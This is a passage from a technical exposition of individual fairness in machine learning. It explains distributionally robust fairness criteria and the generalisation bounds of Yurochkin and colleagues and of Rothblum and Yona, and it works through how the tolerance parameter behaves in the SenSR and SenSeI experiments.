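With γ = 0.10, α = 0.02 and β = 0.05, at least 95% of people have error rates between 8% and 12%. The definition compares everybody's error rates instead of the outputs for comparable people, so it doesn't need a fair metric, but it requires labels for the same people on many tasks. Kearns and colleagues prove that the guarantee also holds for new people and new tasks if the training data contain enough of both.

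An experiment applied the method to American census data, with 200 neighbourhoods as the individuals and 50 yes-or-no variables to predict. Tightening the constraint brought the neighbourhoods' error rates closer together but raised the overall error. The method did considerably better than simply mixing in random guesses, which equalises error rates by making everyone's worse. On 200 new neighbourhoods and 25 new tasks, error and unfairness were both higher than in training, but the trade-off between them had the same shape. The sample was too small for the theory to guarantee these results.

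Average individual fairness gives someone who applies for many jobs a guarantee about the rate of errors across her own applications, but it means much less to someone who applies for only one. Two people can also have equal error rates and still be treated unequally. The errors about Emily might all be undeserved interviews, while those about Lakisha are all undeserved rejections. Kearns and colleagues have a version that equalises only false positive rates, and the same approach works for false negative rates.

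More recently, Taturyan and colleagues have averaged over possible populations. Their training method limits how much a model's acceptance rate varies as the share of a protected group changes. This helps an employer whose applicants change from year to year, but because the method constrains a group rate, it gives an individual no guarantee about how the model treats comparable people.

### When the harm falls on a few

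All these guarantees allow exceptions, as does approximate metric-fairness, a version of the original rule that tolerates a small share of violating pairs. The exceptions may all affect the same kind of person.

The average can still reveal harm to a small minority. Suppose a model lowers the output by 0.4 for every Black woman, and the fair metric ignores race and sex. The auditor can then match every applicant with a counterpart at zero distance whose output differs by 0.4, so the average change is 0.4 however few Black women applied. Harm is easier to miss when it depends on a rare feature that the metric does take into account. Suppose the model marks down only Black women who have had a career break, and 5% of applicants have had one. Only those applicants have a counterpart at zero distance whose output differs by 0.4. If the metric puts applicants without a career break very far from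 those with one, the average stays close to 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02.

If such a group makes up a share g of the population, the guarantee ensures only that at most δ/(τg) of its members are affected, since everyone affected might belong to it. To ensure that no more than a tenth of the applicants with career breaks face a change of 0.4, δ would have to be 0.002 instead of 0.02.

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, accept the use of averages but urge caution when a decision can do serious harm. They argue that a rule that works well on average comes with no guarantee for a specific person. Automation makes this worse because a popular hiring algorithm can underrate the same applicant everywhere, leaving no other employer to judge them differently. Appealing to human dignity, they say that in high-stakes cases a decision-maker should presume that the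 person is an exception until sufficiently confident otherwise. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that inconsistencies between individuals are still reported in real deployments when aggregate measures look acceptable.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar question in an employment case, *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written examination, which 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. The agency promoted 22.9% of the black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and argued that this result was a complete defence. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that the law protected individual employees, so promoting other black candidates did not excuse excluding the four who sued. Their exclusion could be justified only if the examination measured skills relevant to the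 job.

That reasoning is a stronger objection to group parity than to distributional individual fairness. Changes in output are never negative, so good treatment of one applicant can't cancel bad treatment of another and can only dilute it by adding a zero to the average.

Averaging over many smaller sets can reduce the dilution. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* uses a large collection of overlapping sets of pairs and compares the average difference in output with the average fair distance in each set. Suppose the average distance in one set is 0.01 and the average difference in output may exceed it by at most 0.01. Then for at least 90% of the pairs in that set, the outputs, on a scale from −1 to 1, differ by no more than the pair's own distance plus 0.2.

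The sets can't be arbitrarily small, because the sample size needed for the guarantee doubles when the smallest set halves. A rule that equalises group rates also can't protect every conceivable group. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) points out that anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified.

### Finding the people behind the average

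Yurochkin and colleagues concede that their test detects only aggregate violations, but stress that the unfair map shows where those violations are. Xue and colleagues, for example, trained a simple model on data about COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and let the auditor change only race and sex. Among people over 45, the model correctly classified 31 black men and 19 white men as reoffenders, but would have classified them as non-reoffenders had they been white women. The map also showed young white men and women whom the model correctly classified as non-reoffenders, but would have classified as reoffenders had they been black men. It showed no such differences for people aged 25 to 45.

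Cen and Raghavan say it is usually impossible to know who the exceptions are, since a decision-maker who knew could correct the decisions. Their point applies only partly here, because an auditor can see that a model treats two comparable people differently without knowing the right decision.

The people the map moves are not always the ones the model harms. The map turns Emily into Lakisha, for example, but the model underrates Lakisha, and a real Lakisha in the data may not move at all. With the men over 45, by contrast, the people who move are the ones the model treats more harshly, and its error is being too lenient towards the women.

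The budget can also leave people out of the map. In the example of four applicants, moving the third to a counterpart would add 0.2 to the loss, but this applicant does not move until the tolerance exceeds 0.0075, because moving the first two adds more loss per unit of transport cost. The incomplete searches that Maity and colleagues warn about can miss other people. A model can also pass when the map does include people, because the criterion only compares one number with δ. Someone therefore has to look at the individual cases and decide whether they are acceptable.

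## Proofs that the criterion generalises from a sample

An auditor who checks a model on a sample wants to know whether the result holds for people outside it. A property generalises if a model that has it on a large random sample will almost certainly have it, or come close, in the whole population. The original rule for pairs does not generalise, because a sample can miss the few people whom a model treats unfairly. Rules based on averages do generalise, although the published proofs require enormous samples.

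### Why the exact rule fails

The exact rule makes fair models hard to learn as well as to audit. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, prove this with an artificial population where each person is a string of plus and minus signs, and all strings are equally likely. Each person's label is their first sign, so a classifier that outputs the first sign is always right.

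Whether that classifier is fair depends on the metric, and Rothblum and Yona construct two. Under one metric every pair of people is at distance 1, so every classifier is fair. Under the other, each person has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 with the opposite label. A fair classifier must then give both people the same chance of a positive outcome, which makes its average error 1/2.

A pseudorandom generator, a tool from cryptography, hides the counterparts so that no fast algorithm can tell the two metrics apart, even given a full description of the metric. A fast learner that must never break the rule therefore has to act as if the counterparts existed, and it does little better than guessing even under the metric that has none. The proof makes the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Rothblum and Yona concede that their metrics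 are contrived, so learning could still be feasible for more natural ones.

Their remedy is to tolerate a small share of bad pairs. A classifier h is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair if

P( |h(X) − h(X′)| > d(X, X′) + γ ) ≤ α,

where X and X′ are two people drawn at random from the population. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the outcome probabilities may differ by more than the pair's distance plus five percentage points in at most 1% of pairs.

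This version generalises from the sample to the population. Suppose an auditor will accept an increase of a in α and of g in γ between the two. A sample size proportional to r² log(1/t)/(a²g²), where r measures the complexity of the class of models, is enough to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − t, every model in the class that is (α, γ)-fair on the sample is (α + a, γ + g)-fair in the population. Halving either a or g requires four times as many people. The guarantee covers all the models at once, a property called uniform convergence, so it applies even to a model that the developer chose for doing well on that sample.

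A sample of 1,001 people contains 500,500 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each person appears in 1,000 of them. Rothblum and Yona therefore use only 500 pairs that have nobody in common. They also replace the sharp cutoff between permitted and forbidden differences with a gradual transition, which is why γ has to increase.

Approximate metric-fairness guarantees nothing to any single person. With α = 0.01, it ensures that at most 10% of people are in violation with more than 10% of the population. It can also be a weak requirement when few random pairs are comparable, though Rothblum and Yona do not state this explicitly. If only one pair in 1,000 is close under the metric, a classifier could treat every close pair unfairly and still pass with α = 0.001. In the artificial population with strings of 50 signs, the chance that two random people are counterparts is below one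 in 10¹⁵. The approximate rule is easier to learn there because the pairs that made the exact rule hard to learn are too rare to affect it.

Distributionally robust fairness avoids this weakness because the auditor constructs a counterpart for each person instead of relying on the sample to contain comparable pairs. She then averages over people rather than pairs.

### The theorem for worst-case risk

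Yurochkin and colleagues published their generalisation theorem in 2020. Let V(h) be the worst-case risk of model h over all distributions within ε of the true population, and let Vₙ(h) be the same quantity computed from a sample of n people. The theorem limits the largest difference between them,

Δ = max over h of |V(h) − Vₙ(h)|.

If the auditor knows the fair metric exactly (a wrong metric adds another term), then with probability at least 1 − t

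Δ ≤ 48C/√n + 48LD²/√(nε) + M√(log(2/t)/(2n)).

The other symbols have these meanings:

- M is the largest possible loss. All losses lie between 0 and M.
- D is the largest fair distance between any two people.
- L limits how fast the loss changes. If two people have the same label, their losses differ by at most L times the fair distance between them.
- C, the entropy integral, measures the complexity of the class of models.

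Let N(r) be the smallest number of loss functions needed to approximate the loss of every model in the class to within r, for every possible person. C is the integral of √log N(r) over all r > 0. A class with one model has N(r) = 1 and C = 0. For a class with p adjustable parameters, *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) gives the bound N(r) ≤ (1 + A/r)^p, where A is the range of the parameters multiplied by the fastest rate at which the loss changes with them. Under this bound, C grows at most in proportion to √p if A and M stay the same.

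### How the proof works

The proof starts from duality. Let λₙ be the dual price for the sample, so that Vₙ(h) equals λₙε plus the sample average of ℓ_λₙ, the highest loss for each person after paying for the move. Every price gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, so V(h) is at most λₙε plus the population average of the same function. Subtracting gives

V(h) − Vₙ(h) ≤ E[ℓ_λₙ(Z, h)] − (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ_λₙ(Zᵢ, h).

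The same argument with the population's optimal dual variable gives an upper bound on Vₙ(h) − V(h). The proof now has to compare a function's population average with its sample average, rather than compare two worst cases. Because λₙ depends on the sample, these averages must be close for every model and every value of the dual variable that could be optimal.

The next step limits those prices. The fairness gap equals λε plus the average net gain from moving people. That gain cannot be negative, because staying put is free, so λε is at most the gap. By the assumption about L, moving someone a distance d adds at most Ld to the loss. If the average squared distance is at most ε, the average distance is at most √ε, so the gap is at most L√ε. Dividing by ε gives

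λ ≤ L/√ε.

This is a slightly shorter way to derive a bound that Yurochkin and colleagues took from *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017). In the earlier sample of four applicants, the first has a counterpart at distance 0.1 that adds 0.6 to the loss, so L must be at least 6. With L = 6 and ε = 0.005, the bound on λ is about 85, compared with a true value of 15.

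The next step of the proof uses the class of all functions ℓ_λ, one for each combination of a model and a value of λ between 0 and L/√ε. Their values lie between 0 and M, so replacing one person in the sample changes any sample average by at most M/n. The largest difference between a sample average and its population average is therefore unlikely to be far from its expected value. The last term of the theorem accounts for this deviation.

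The expected value itself is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the function class. To compute this complexity, one tosses a coin for each person in a sample, multiplies each function's value for that person by +1 or −1 depending on the toss, and finds the function with the highest average product. The complexity is the mean of this highest average over many samples and tosses. It is zero for a class containing a single function. A very flexible class nearly always contains a function that happens to match the tosses, and such a class can fit chance patterns in a sample just as easily.

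Dudley's entropy integral gives an upper bound on this complexity. Take two functions in the class, with models h₁ and h₂ and multipliers λ₁ and λ₂. Their values for any person differ by at most the largest difference between the two models' losses plus D²|λ₁ − λ₂|, because no permitted move has a squared distance above D². A finite set of representative models and a finite grid of multipliers therefore approximate the whole class. The entropy integral turns the sizes of these sets into a bound of 24C/√n + 24LD²/√(nε) on the Rademacher complexity, and doubling it gives the first two terms of the theorem. The second term comes entirely from the grid of multipliers, which has to cover an interval of length L/√ε.

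Lee and Raginsky explain that the proof measures complexity over all possible people, not only those in the data, because the auditor may move someone to a part of the feature space where the population has nobody. The proof must control the losses there too.

### What follows for training and auditing

Yurochkin and colleagues draw two conclusions. The first is that training works if the class contains an accurate, fair model. Suppose that some model h̄ has a worst-case risk of at most δ* in the population, and let ĥ be the model with the lowest worst-case risk on the sample. Then

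V(ĥ) ≤ Vₙ(ĥ) + Δ ≤ Vₙ(h̄) + Δ ≤ V(h̄) + 2Δ ≤ δ* + 2Δ.

The middle step holds because ĥ does at least as well as h̄ on the sample. Since losses are nonnegative, the fairness gap of ĥ is also at most δ* + 2Δ.

The published bound on the gap of ĥ can be tightened to δ* − r* + 2Δ if no model in the class has an ordinary risk below r*. For example, if the most accurate model has a risk of 0.10 and the best worst-case risk is 0.15, the published bound is 0.15 plus the sampling error, and the tighter bound is 0.05 plus the same error. If a perfectly fair model is also the most accurate, the tighter bound is the sampling error alone. Both bounds assume that training finds the best model in the class, which nobody can generally guarantee for a neural network.

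The second conclusion is that the fairness gap on the sample is within 2Δ of the gap in the population, because the worst-case risk and the ordinary risk on the sample are both close to their population values. Yurochkin and colleagues therefore call the sample gap a certificate of individual fairness. As printed, their proposition limits only how far the sample gap can exceed the population gap. A certificate must limit how far the population gap can exceed the sample gap, and the proof establishes this too.

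### The numbers for 36,000 people

The size of Δ decides whether these conclusions are of any practical use. In one experiment, Yurochkin and colleagues predicted incomes in the Adult census dataset, which has 45,222 people after cleaning. They trained on 80% of them, or about 36,000, with a tolerance of 0.001. They do not evaluate their bound for this experiment, but it is easy to do with L = D = M = 1. The second term alone is

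48/√(36,000 × 0.001) = 48/6 = 8.

When losses lie between 0 and 1, two worst-case risks cannot differ by more than 1, so a limit of 8 is useless. Reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 230 million people. Setting D to 1 is also generous, because Yurochkin and colleagues scaled the continuous features to have a standard deviation of 1, and two people can easily be several standard deviations apart. The term grows with the square of D, so a diameter of 3 would raise it to 72.

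The other terms are smaller. The last is about 0.007 at 95% confidence. The first is about C/4 and depends on the models. For a class with 100 parameters and A = 1, the covering bound allows C to be as large as 11, which gives a first term of about 2.9. The first term would be much larger for a network with thousands of parameters.

The theorem shows that, for a fixed tolerance and class of models, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it provides no usable certificate at this sample size. Rothblum and Yona's result has the same weakness. With 36,000 people, an extra slack of 0.1 in γ and 95% confidence, their explicit formula allows an error of at least 4.2 in a share of pairs that cannot exceed 1.

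### An assumption that already contains the conclusion

The 2020 theorem has a deeper problem that more data would not solve. It assumes that losses differ by at most L times the fair distance, but the fair metric puts people who differ only in a sensitive direction at distance zero, so their losses must be equal. The theorem therefore applies only to models that already have the same loss for Emily and Lakisha. It does not apply to the model in the earlier example, which favours Emily, because its losses for the two women are 0.01 and 0.16 and no finite L can account for the difference.

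Yurochkin and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They stress that L may be much larger than the constant in the original fairness rule, so most models that meet the assumption are not individually fair in a meaningful sense. This is a good answer for people at a positive distance from each other, but a larger L makes no difference when the distance is zero.

Even at positive distances, the assumption gives a better guarantee than the theorem does for any realistic sample. The proof showed that the gap is at most L√ε for every model the theorem covers. With L = 1 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.032, and the auditor has not looked at any data. The sampling error in the theorem is smaller than L√ε only if

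48LD²/√(nε) < L√ε, that is, n > (48D²/ε)².

L cancels out. With D = 1 and ε = 0.001, an auditor would need more than 2.3 billion people before the theorem could improve on its own assumption. (This comparison is not in the paper.)

One could try to make the theorem apply by setting the distance between Emily and Lakisha to a small positive number, such as 0.01. Their losses differ by 0.15, so L would then have to be at least 15. The second term is proportional to L, so with 36,000 people it would rise from 8 to at least 120.

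### A version that needs only bounded distances

Yurochkin and Sun removed the assumption in 2021, in their theorem for distributional individual fairness. Let Rₙ(h) be the sample value of R(h), the largest average change in output that the auditor can cause within the budget. With probability at least 1 − t, every model in the class satisfies

|Rₙ(h) − R(h)| ≤ 48(J + D_X D_Y/ε)/√n + D_Y √(log(2/t)/(2n)).

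D_X is the largest fair distance between two people, and D_Y is the largest distance between two outputs. J is the entropy integral for the functions that compare a model's outputs for two people. The theorem only requires all three to be finite.

The proof follows the same steps as before, except for the limit on the price. Leaving a person in place changes the output by zero at no cost, so the average net gain is at least zero and λε is at most R(h). No average change in output can exceed D_Y, so

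λ ≤ D_Y/ε.

The argument does not depend on how fast the output changes with distance. Yurochkin and Sun describe this bound as the main technical novelty of their proof and note that earlier work relied on smooth losses. Their theorem therefore covers a model that gives Emily 0.9 and Lakisha 0.6. Such a model has a large R(h), and Rₙ(h) would also be large on a big enough sample.

The 2021 theorem has a factor of 1/ε where the earlier one has 1/√ε, but its ε limits the distance rather than the squared distance, so the equivalent of 0.001 is about 0.032. With this ε, D_X = D_Y = 1 and 36,000 people, the term containing ε is again 8. The 2021 theorem corrects the logic of the earlier one but does not improve the numbers.

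It also leads to a more flexible result about training. Yurochkin and Sun minimise a total, the ordinary risk plus ρ × R(h). If some model in the class has a total of δ₀ in the population, the trained model has a total of at most δ₀ plus twice the sampling error. Since the risk is not negative, the trained model's R(h) is at most this bound divided by ρ. For example, if one model has a risk of 0.15 and an R(h) of 0.01, its total with ρ = 5 is 0.20, so the trained model's R(h) is at most 0.04 plus two-fifths of the sampling error. A larger ρ gives a tighter limit on unequal treatment but may make the trained model less accurate.

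### Averaging over people does the work

Yurochkin and colleagues name generalisation as one of the main benefits of measuring distances between datasets rather than between individuals. A simple case, which neither paper works out, suggests that the averaging deserves the credit. Suppose the tolerance is zero. The auditor can then make only free moves, such as changing a name, and she can make them for everybody without using any budget. She gives each person the free counterpart with the highest loss, so the worst-case risk is

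V₀(h) = E[m(Z, h)], where m((x, y), h) = max { ℓ((x′, y), h) : d(x, x′) = 0 }.

This is an ordinary average of one number per person. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) studies averages of the same form, in which an adversary alters each input within a fixed neighbourhood to fool a classifier.

Estimating V₀(h) from a sample requires no dual price. If two models' losses never differ by more than r, then their values of m never differ by more than r either, because each maximum is over the same set of counterparts. Taking the maximum therefore does not make the class any more complex. Dudley's theorem and the argument about fluctuations give, with probability at least 1 − t,

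Δ ≤ 24C/√n + M√(log(2/t)/(2n)).

The bound does not contain ε, L or D. It applies to models that treat Emily and Lakisha differently, and it would also hold if the auditor could move each person anywhere within a fixed radius.

The original rule for pairs fails to generalise because it also takes a maximum over people. If a model treats one applicant in 10,000 unfairly, a sample can easily miss all such applicants, and an auditor who checks only the sample will wrongly conclude that the model obeys the rule. Those applicants can add at most M/10,000 to an average, so missing them hardly affects the estimate of V₀(h), but averaging also gives rare groups little protection for the same reason.

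These results about samples assume that the auditor can find each person's worst counterpart. In Rothblum and Yona's artificial population, if a wrong prediction has a loss of 1, the classifier that reads the first sign has a worst-case risk of 1 under the metric with hidden counterparts. This is because moving everybody to a counterpart has no transport cost and makes every prediction wrong. The worst-case average would also be 1 for a sample of any size, but no fast algorithm can find the counterparts, so no real auditor could compute it.

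### What a shared budget adds

With a positive tolerance, the auditor has to divide a budget between people, and the proof has to allow for an unknown price. This need not cost nearly as much as the 2020 theorem suggests. Lee and Raginsky had already proved a more general result in 2017 that assumes bounded losses but no Lipschitz constant. In the notation used here, if λ is the dual price for the sample, then

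V(h) ≤ Vₙ(h) + ε + M√log(λ + 1)/√n + 24C/√n + Ms/√n

for every model at once, except with probability at most 2e^(−2s²). A matching inequality limits Vₙ(h).

The multiplier λ enters the bound only through a logarithm because it is enough to consider whole-number values of λ. Rounding λ up to the next whole number adds at most ε to the term λε and cannot increase ℓ_λ. λ cannot exceed M/ε, since λε is at most the fairness gap, which is at most M. Tu and colleagues use the same limit. With M = 1 and ε = 0.001, this leaves 1,000 whole-number values to check.

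For 36,000 people, the terms that depend on ε now add up to 0.001 + 0.014 = 0.015, compared with 8 in the 2020 theorem. The last term, at 95% confidence, is about 0.007. Lee and Raginsky assume an ordinary metric and a bounded space, but the rounding argument needs neither. Combined with Zhang and colleagues' proof of duality, it also covers a fair metric that assigns zero distance to name changes, with an infinite transport cost for changing labels, though neither paper combines the two arguments. The large error in the 2020 theorem therefore comes from its proof, not from the shared budget.

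*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) shows that the worst-case risk on a sample can bound the population's worst-case risk from above at a smaller tolerance, with no error term. The result covers neural networks, but it assumes that only identical people are at distance zero, so it excludes metrics that ignore a change of name. The constants are also large. If the largest loss and the entropy integral are both 1, the tolerance shrinks by at least 48/√n. For 36,000 people that is about 0.25, far more than a tolerance of 0.001.

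*PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) builds a generalisation bound for group fairness into training, so that the developer minimises an upper bound on unfairness in the population, not just unfairness in the sample. According to the paper, most existing guarantees cover only predictive accuracy, and those for fairness usually apply after training.

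The complexity of the models remains the main obstacle. In the class with 100 parameters, the term 24C/√n can still be as large as 1.4 with a sample of 36,000 people, and it grows with the number of parameters. The term is needed because the guarantee has to hold for every model the developer might have chosen using the sample. An auditor can drop it by testing one finished model on people whose data the developer did not use for training.

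## What the tolerance parameter controls

An auditor who tests a finished model still has to choose the tolerance ε, which Yurochkin and colleagues call a moving budget. Whether the model passes can depend on this choice. A value of ε means little without its units, and it doesn't limit changes that the metric treats as zero distance, such as a new name on a CV.

### Squared and unsquared budgets

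The 2020 criterion limits the average squared fair distance, and the 2021 definition limits the average distance itself. A square root converts one budget into the other if everybody moves equally far, but not if the auditor moves only some people:

| Plan | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody moves by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| One person in 10 moves by 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
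| One person in 100 moves by 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The unsquared budget of 0.1 permits all three plans, but the squared budget of 0.01 rules out the second. Squaring gives long moves relatively more weight, so no conversion makes the two criteria identical.

The formal definition also does not reliably indicate the units used in the experiments. Yurochkin and Sun use squared differences there, so their ε values are in squared units. inFairness, an IBM software library that implements both training methods, follows the same convention. Its *Source code for inFairness.distances.mahalanobis_distance* computes the squared form and labels it a distance. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* takes the square root at the end, as textbooks do, so its radius of 0.1 corresponds to an ε of 0.01 for squared distances.

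The effect of a given tolerance also depends on the scale of the features. Recording experience in months instead of years multiplies every squared distance by 144. Measuring features in standard deviations, as in the Adult experiments, avoids this problem. If experience has a standard deviation of five years, a tolerance of 0.001 lets the auditor change everybody's experience by about two months, or change one person in 1,000 by five years. A tolerance of 0.1 allows a change of about 19 months for everybody.

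### An example with an exact answer

A small invented example gives a formula for the effect of ε. Each applicant has a merit score and a sensitive attribute with two values. Changing the attribute has zero transport cost, and it raises the loss by 0.4 for half of the applicants and lowers it for the others. Changing merit by t has a transport cost of t², and lowering merit by t adds 0.5t to any applicant's loss.

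The auditor first changes the attribute of everyone whose loss would rise. This adds 0.4/2 = 0.2 to the average loss and uses none of the budget. She then spends the whole budget on merit. If she lowers the merit of applicant i by tᵢ, the extra loss is 0.5 times the average of the tᵢ, and the average of the tᵢ² must not exceed ε. An average is never larger than the square root of the average square, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are the same. Her best plan is therefore to lower everybody's merit by √ε, and the fairness gap is

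gap(ε) = 0.2 + 0.5√ε.

The dual variable λ is the slope of this curve, 0.5/(2√ε) = 0.25/√ε. The dual problem gives the same value. For a given λ, the best move t for each applicant maximises 0.5t − λt², so t = 0.25/λ. Setting t² equal to ε then gives λ = 0.25/√ε.

| Tolerance ε | Fall in everybody's merit | Fairness gap | Dual price λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.205 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
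| 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.358 | 0.79 |

The tolerance limits only moves outside the sensitive subspace, so the auditor can reach a gap of 0.2 even at zero tolerance. Multiplying the tolerance by 1,000 adds only 0.153. If the transport cost of changing merit by t were |t| instead of t², the gap at tolerance ε would be 0.2 + 0.5ε, and a tolerance of 0.1 would give 0.25 instead of 0.358.

Some changes to features other than gender and race count only partly against the tolerance. In the Adult experiments, the sensitive subspace contains a direction for gender, one for race, and a third that combines the other features into a prediction of gender. The more a feature contributes to that prediction, the less a change in it counts. For example, if a change in marital status has length 1 and its component along the third direction is 0.6, only the remaining squared length, 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, counts.

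### Very small and very large tolerances

As ε shrinks towards zero in the example, the gap falls to 0.2 and λ rises without limit. Changing merit by a small amount t adds loss in proportion to t but uses only t² of the tolerance, so the added loss per unit of tolerance grows as t shrinks.

Training with a tolerance of ε = 0 still allows changes to the data that have zero distance under the fair metric. It is therefore the same as ordinary training only if the metric assigns a positive distance to every change.

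The formula fails for large ε because merit and loss are both bounded. Suppose that merit runs from 0 to 1 and the applicants are spread evenly along it. Lowering everyone to 0 then requires a tolerance of 1/3 and adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the loss. For every tolerance of 1/3 or more, the gap stays at 0.45, and λ is zero because more tolerance cannot widen it. The distances in the fair metric then have no influence, and only the ban on changing labels still restrains the auditor, who compares each applicant with the worst-treated person anywhere who has the same label.

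Training against such an auditor would produce a useless model. Take the squared error, let p be the share of applicants labelled 1, and let a and b be the lowest and highest estimates that the model gives to anyone. The worst-case risk is

p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)b².

Raising a or lowering b reduces this, so the best model has a = b, and the best common value is p. Every applicant gets the same estimate. (Neither paper discusses this limit.)

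A larger ε therefore makes the test stricter, but past some point the gap it measures includes too many differences in treatment that are justified. This happens to a lesser degree even at ordinary tolerances. At ε = 0.01, the gap in the example is 0.25, of which 0.2 comes from the sensitive attribute and 0.05 from the model's response to merit, which a hiring model should have. An auditor can separate the two parts by also computing the gap at ε = 0.

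### Settings in the published experiments

The 2020 training method, which minimises the worst-case risk, is called SenSR, for sensitive subspace robustness. The 2021 method, which adds the penalty ρ × R(h) to the ordinary risk, is called SenSeI. Their published settings were:

| Method | Task | Tolerance ε | Weight ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenSR | Sentiment prediction | 0.1 | none |
| SenSR | Income (Adult) | 0.001 | none |
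| SenSeI | Toxic online comments | 0 | 5 |
| SenSeI | Occupation from a short biography (Bios) | 0.1 | 5 |
| SenSeI | Income (Adult) | 0.01 | 40 |

The two Adult rows are comparable because Yurochkin and Sun reused the earlier fair metric and both values are in squared units. SenSeI had ten times the budget of SenSR on the same task. If everybody moves equally far, the auditor could move people by 0.1 standard deviations for SenSeI and about 0.03 for SenSR. The sentiment setting should not be compared with these income settings, since its features have a different scale.

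Yurochkin and Sun chose their settings by grid search, trying many combinations on a separate split of the data and keeping the one that worked best. They do not say how they weighed accuracy against fairness in that choice. The value 0.01 therefore came from tuning, not from a judgement about how much two people's schooling or working hours should differ before a model may treat them differently.

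The choice of ε = 0 for toxic comments is easier to interpret. A language model turned each comment into 768 numbers, and Yurochkin and Sun found 25 sensitive directions by swapping identity words such as "gay" and "straight" in the same sentence. With ε = 0, the auditor could move a comment only along those 25 directions, as far as the search allowed. They used the same tolerances for SenSeI and for SenSR, the comparison method, on comments and biographies.

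The code behind both methods treats free and costly moves separately. Yurochkin and colleagues describe a search in two stages:

1. The program moves each person within the sensitive subspace to raise the loss. These moves are free, so it applies no penalty.
2. If ε is above zero, the program starts from the result and searches in every direction, subtracting λ times the squared fair distance from the loss.

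SenSeI applies the same two stages to the change in output. For the Adult data, for example, the first stage took 50 steps of size 5 and the second took 50 steps of size 0.001.

In the 2020 experiments, the step size in the second stage was ε/10, and the SenSeI settings for biographies and incomes have the same ratio. The tolerance therefore affected training through both the multiplier λ and the step size. Small steps may keep the search from making all the moves the theory allows. With ε = 0.01, the auditor could in principle move one person in 100 by a full standard deviation. But if each step changes a feature by roughly the step size, 50 steps of 0.001 change it by only about 0.05, so the search can make small moves for many people but not a long move for a few.

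### Why changing ε does not trade fairness for accuracy

In 2021, Yurochkin and Sun used artificial data to test whether lowering ε makes a model more accurate and less fair. Each point had a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. The fair metric ignored the horizontal one, so points at the same height were comparable, and a fair boundary between positive and negative predictions would be a horizontal line. The labels were biased, because the chance of a positive label at a given height depended on horizontal position.

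They trained a small neural network with SenSR at several tolerances and got a horizontal boundary every time, even at ε = 0. When they trained it with SenSeI and varied the fairness weight ρ instead, the boundary turned gradually from the slanted one that fits the biased labels to the horizontal one. They prefer a separate weight for this reason, and because SenSR ties fairness to accuracy by measuring both with the same loss.

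In the earlier example of unfair labels, where Emily has the label 1 and Lakisha the label 0, simple algebra gives the same result, though neither paper includes it. Suppose that the model gives Emily 0.5 + s and Lakisha 0.5 − s, so s = 0.5 reproduces the labels exactly and s = 0 treats the two women alike. With the squared error,

- the ordinary risk is (0.5 − s)²,
- the worst-case risk is (0.5 + s)², whatever the tolerance,
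- the fairness gap is the difference between them, 2s.

SenSR minimises the worst-case risk, which is the ordinary risk plus the gap. It therefore always gives the gap a weight of 1, and sets s = 0 at every ε. If the developer gives the gap a weight w instead, the quantity to minimise is (0.5 − s)² + 2ws. The best s is then 0.5 − w for weights up to 0.5, and zero for larger weights. For example, a weight of 0.2 gives estimates of 0.8 and 0.2.

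SenSeI behaves in the same way here if it measures the plain difference between outputs, because R(h) is then also 2s. The lack of flexibility in SenSR therefore comes from the fixed weight, and a developer could remove it without giving up the loss-based criterion. The squared output differences in the SenSeI experiments behave a little differently. R(h) becomes 4s², and the best s is 0.5/(1 + 4ρ), which approaches zero as ρ grows but never reaches it. At ρ = 5 the estimates are about 0.524 and 0.476. (The experiments used raw scores instead of probabilities, so these figures do not carry over to them.)

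An adjustable weight is not always an advantage. On the artificial data, the slanted boundary was more accurate only because the labels were biased, and SenSR's result was correct by the metric's standard. It is more useful to be able to adjust the weight when the developer doubts the metric, or when perfectly equal treatment would make the model so inaccurate that nobody would use it.

### Tolerance, violation bound and weight

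An auditor who receives a finished model needs the tolerance ε and the violation bound δ, but not the weight ρ, which affects only training. The auditor measures the violation at tolerance ε and compares it with δ to decide whether the model passes. In the merit-score example, the model passes with δ = 0.22 at any tolerance up to 0.0016, but fails with δ = 0.19 at every tolerance, including zero, because free moves alone add 0.2. A pass is therefore uninformative unless both ε and δ are reported.

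Xue and colleagues say there is no general rule for choosing δ, since it depends on the application and on what the auditor will tolerate. For a tool that predicts reoffending, they suggest setting δ to the rate of miscarriages of justice, so that replacing people with comparable counterparts adds no more errors than the courts already make. Their audit doesn't show how to choose ε, which had no effect because every change had either zero or infinite transport cost.

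In SenSeI, ε and ρ also interact. Suppose a model already ignores the sensitive attribute and its output changes by L for each unit of merit. Moving merit by t then produces a squared output difference of L²t² for a squared distance of t². The auditor can therefore achieve at most R(h) = L²ε, which makes the training penalty ρεL², so only the product of ρ and ε matters for such a model. (This calculation is not in the paper.) In the published settings, the product was 0.5 for biographies and 0.4 for incomes, which are closer together than the separate values of ρ and ε. Dividing ε by ten and multiplying ρ by ten leaves the penalty on merit unchanged but makes the penalty on the sensitive attribute ten times as large.

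The symbols also differ between papers. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* writes the tolerance as γ and uses ε for the violation bound. Ehyaei and colleagues write the tolerance as δ. In the code for the SenSeI experiments, the variable named "ro" holds ε, and "fair_reg" holds ρ.

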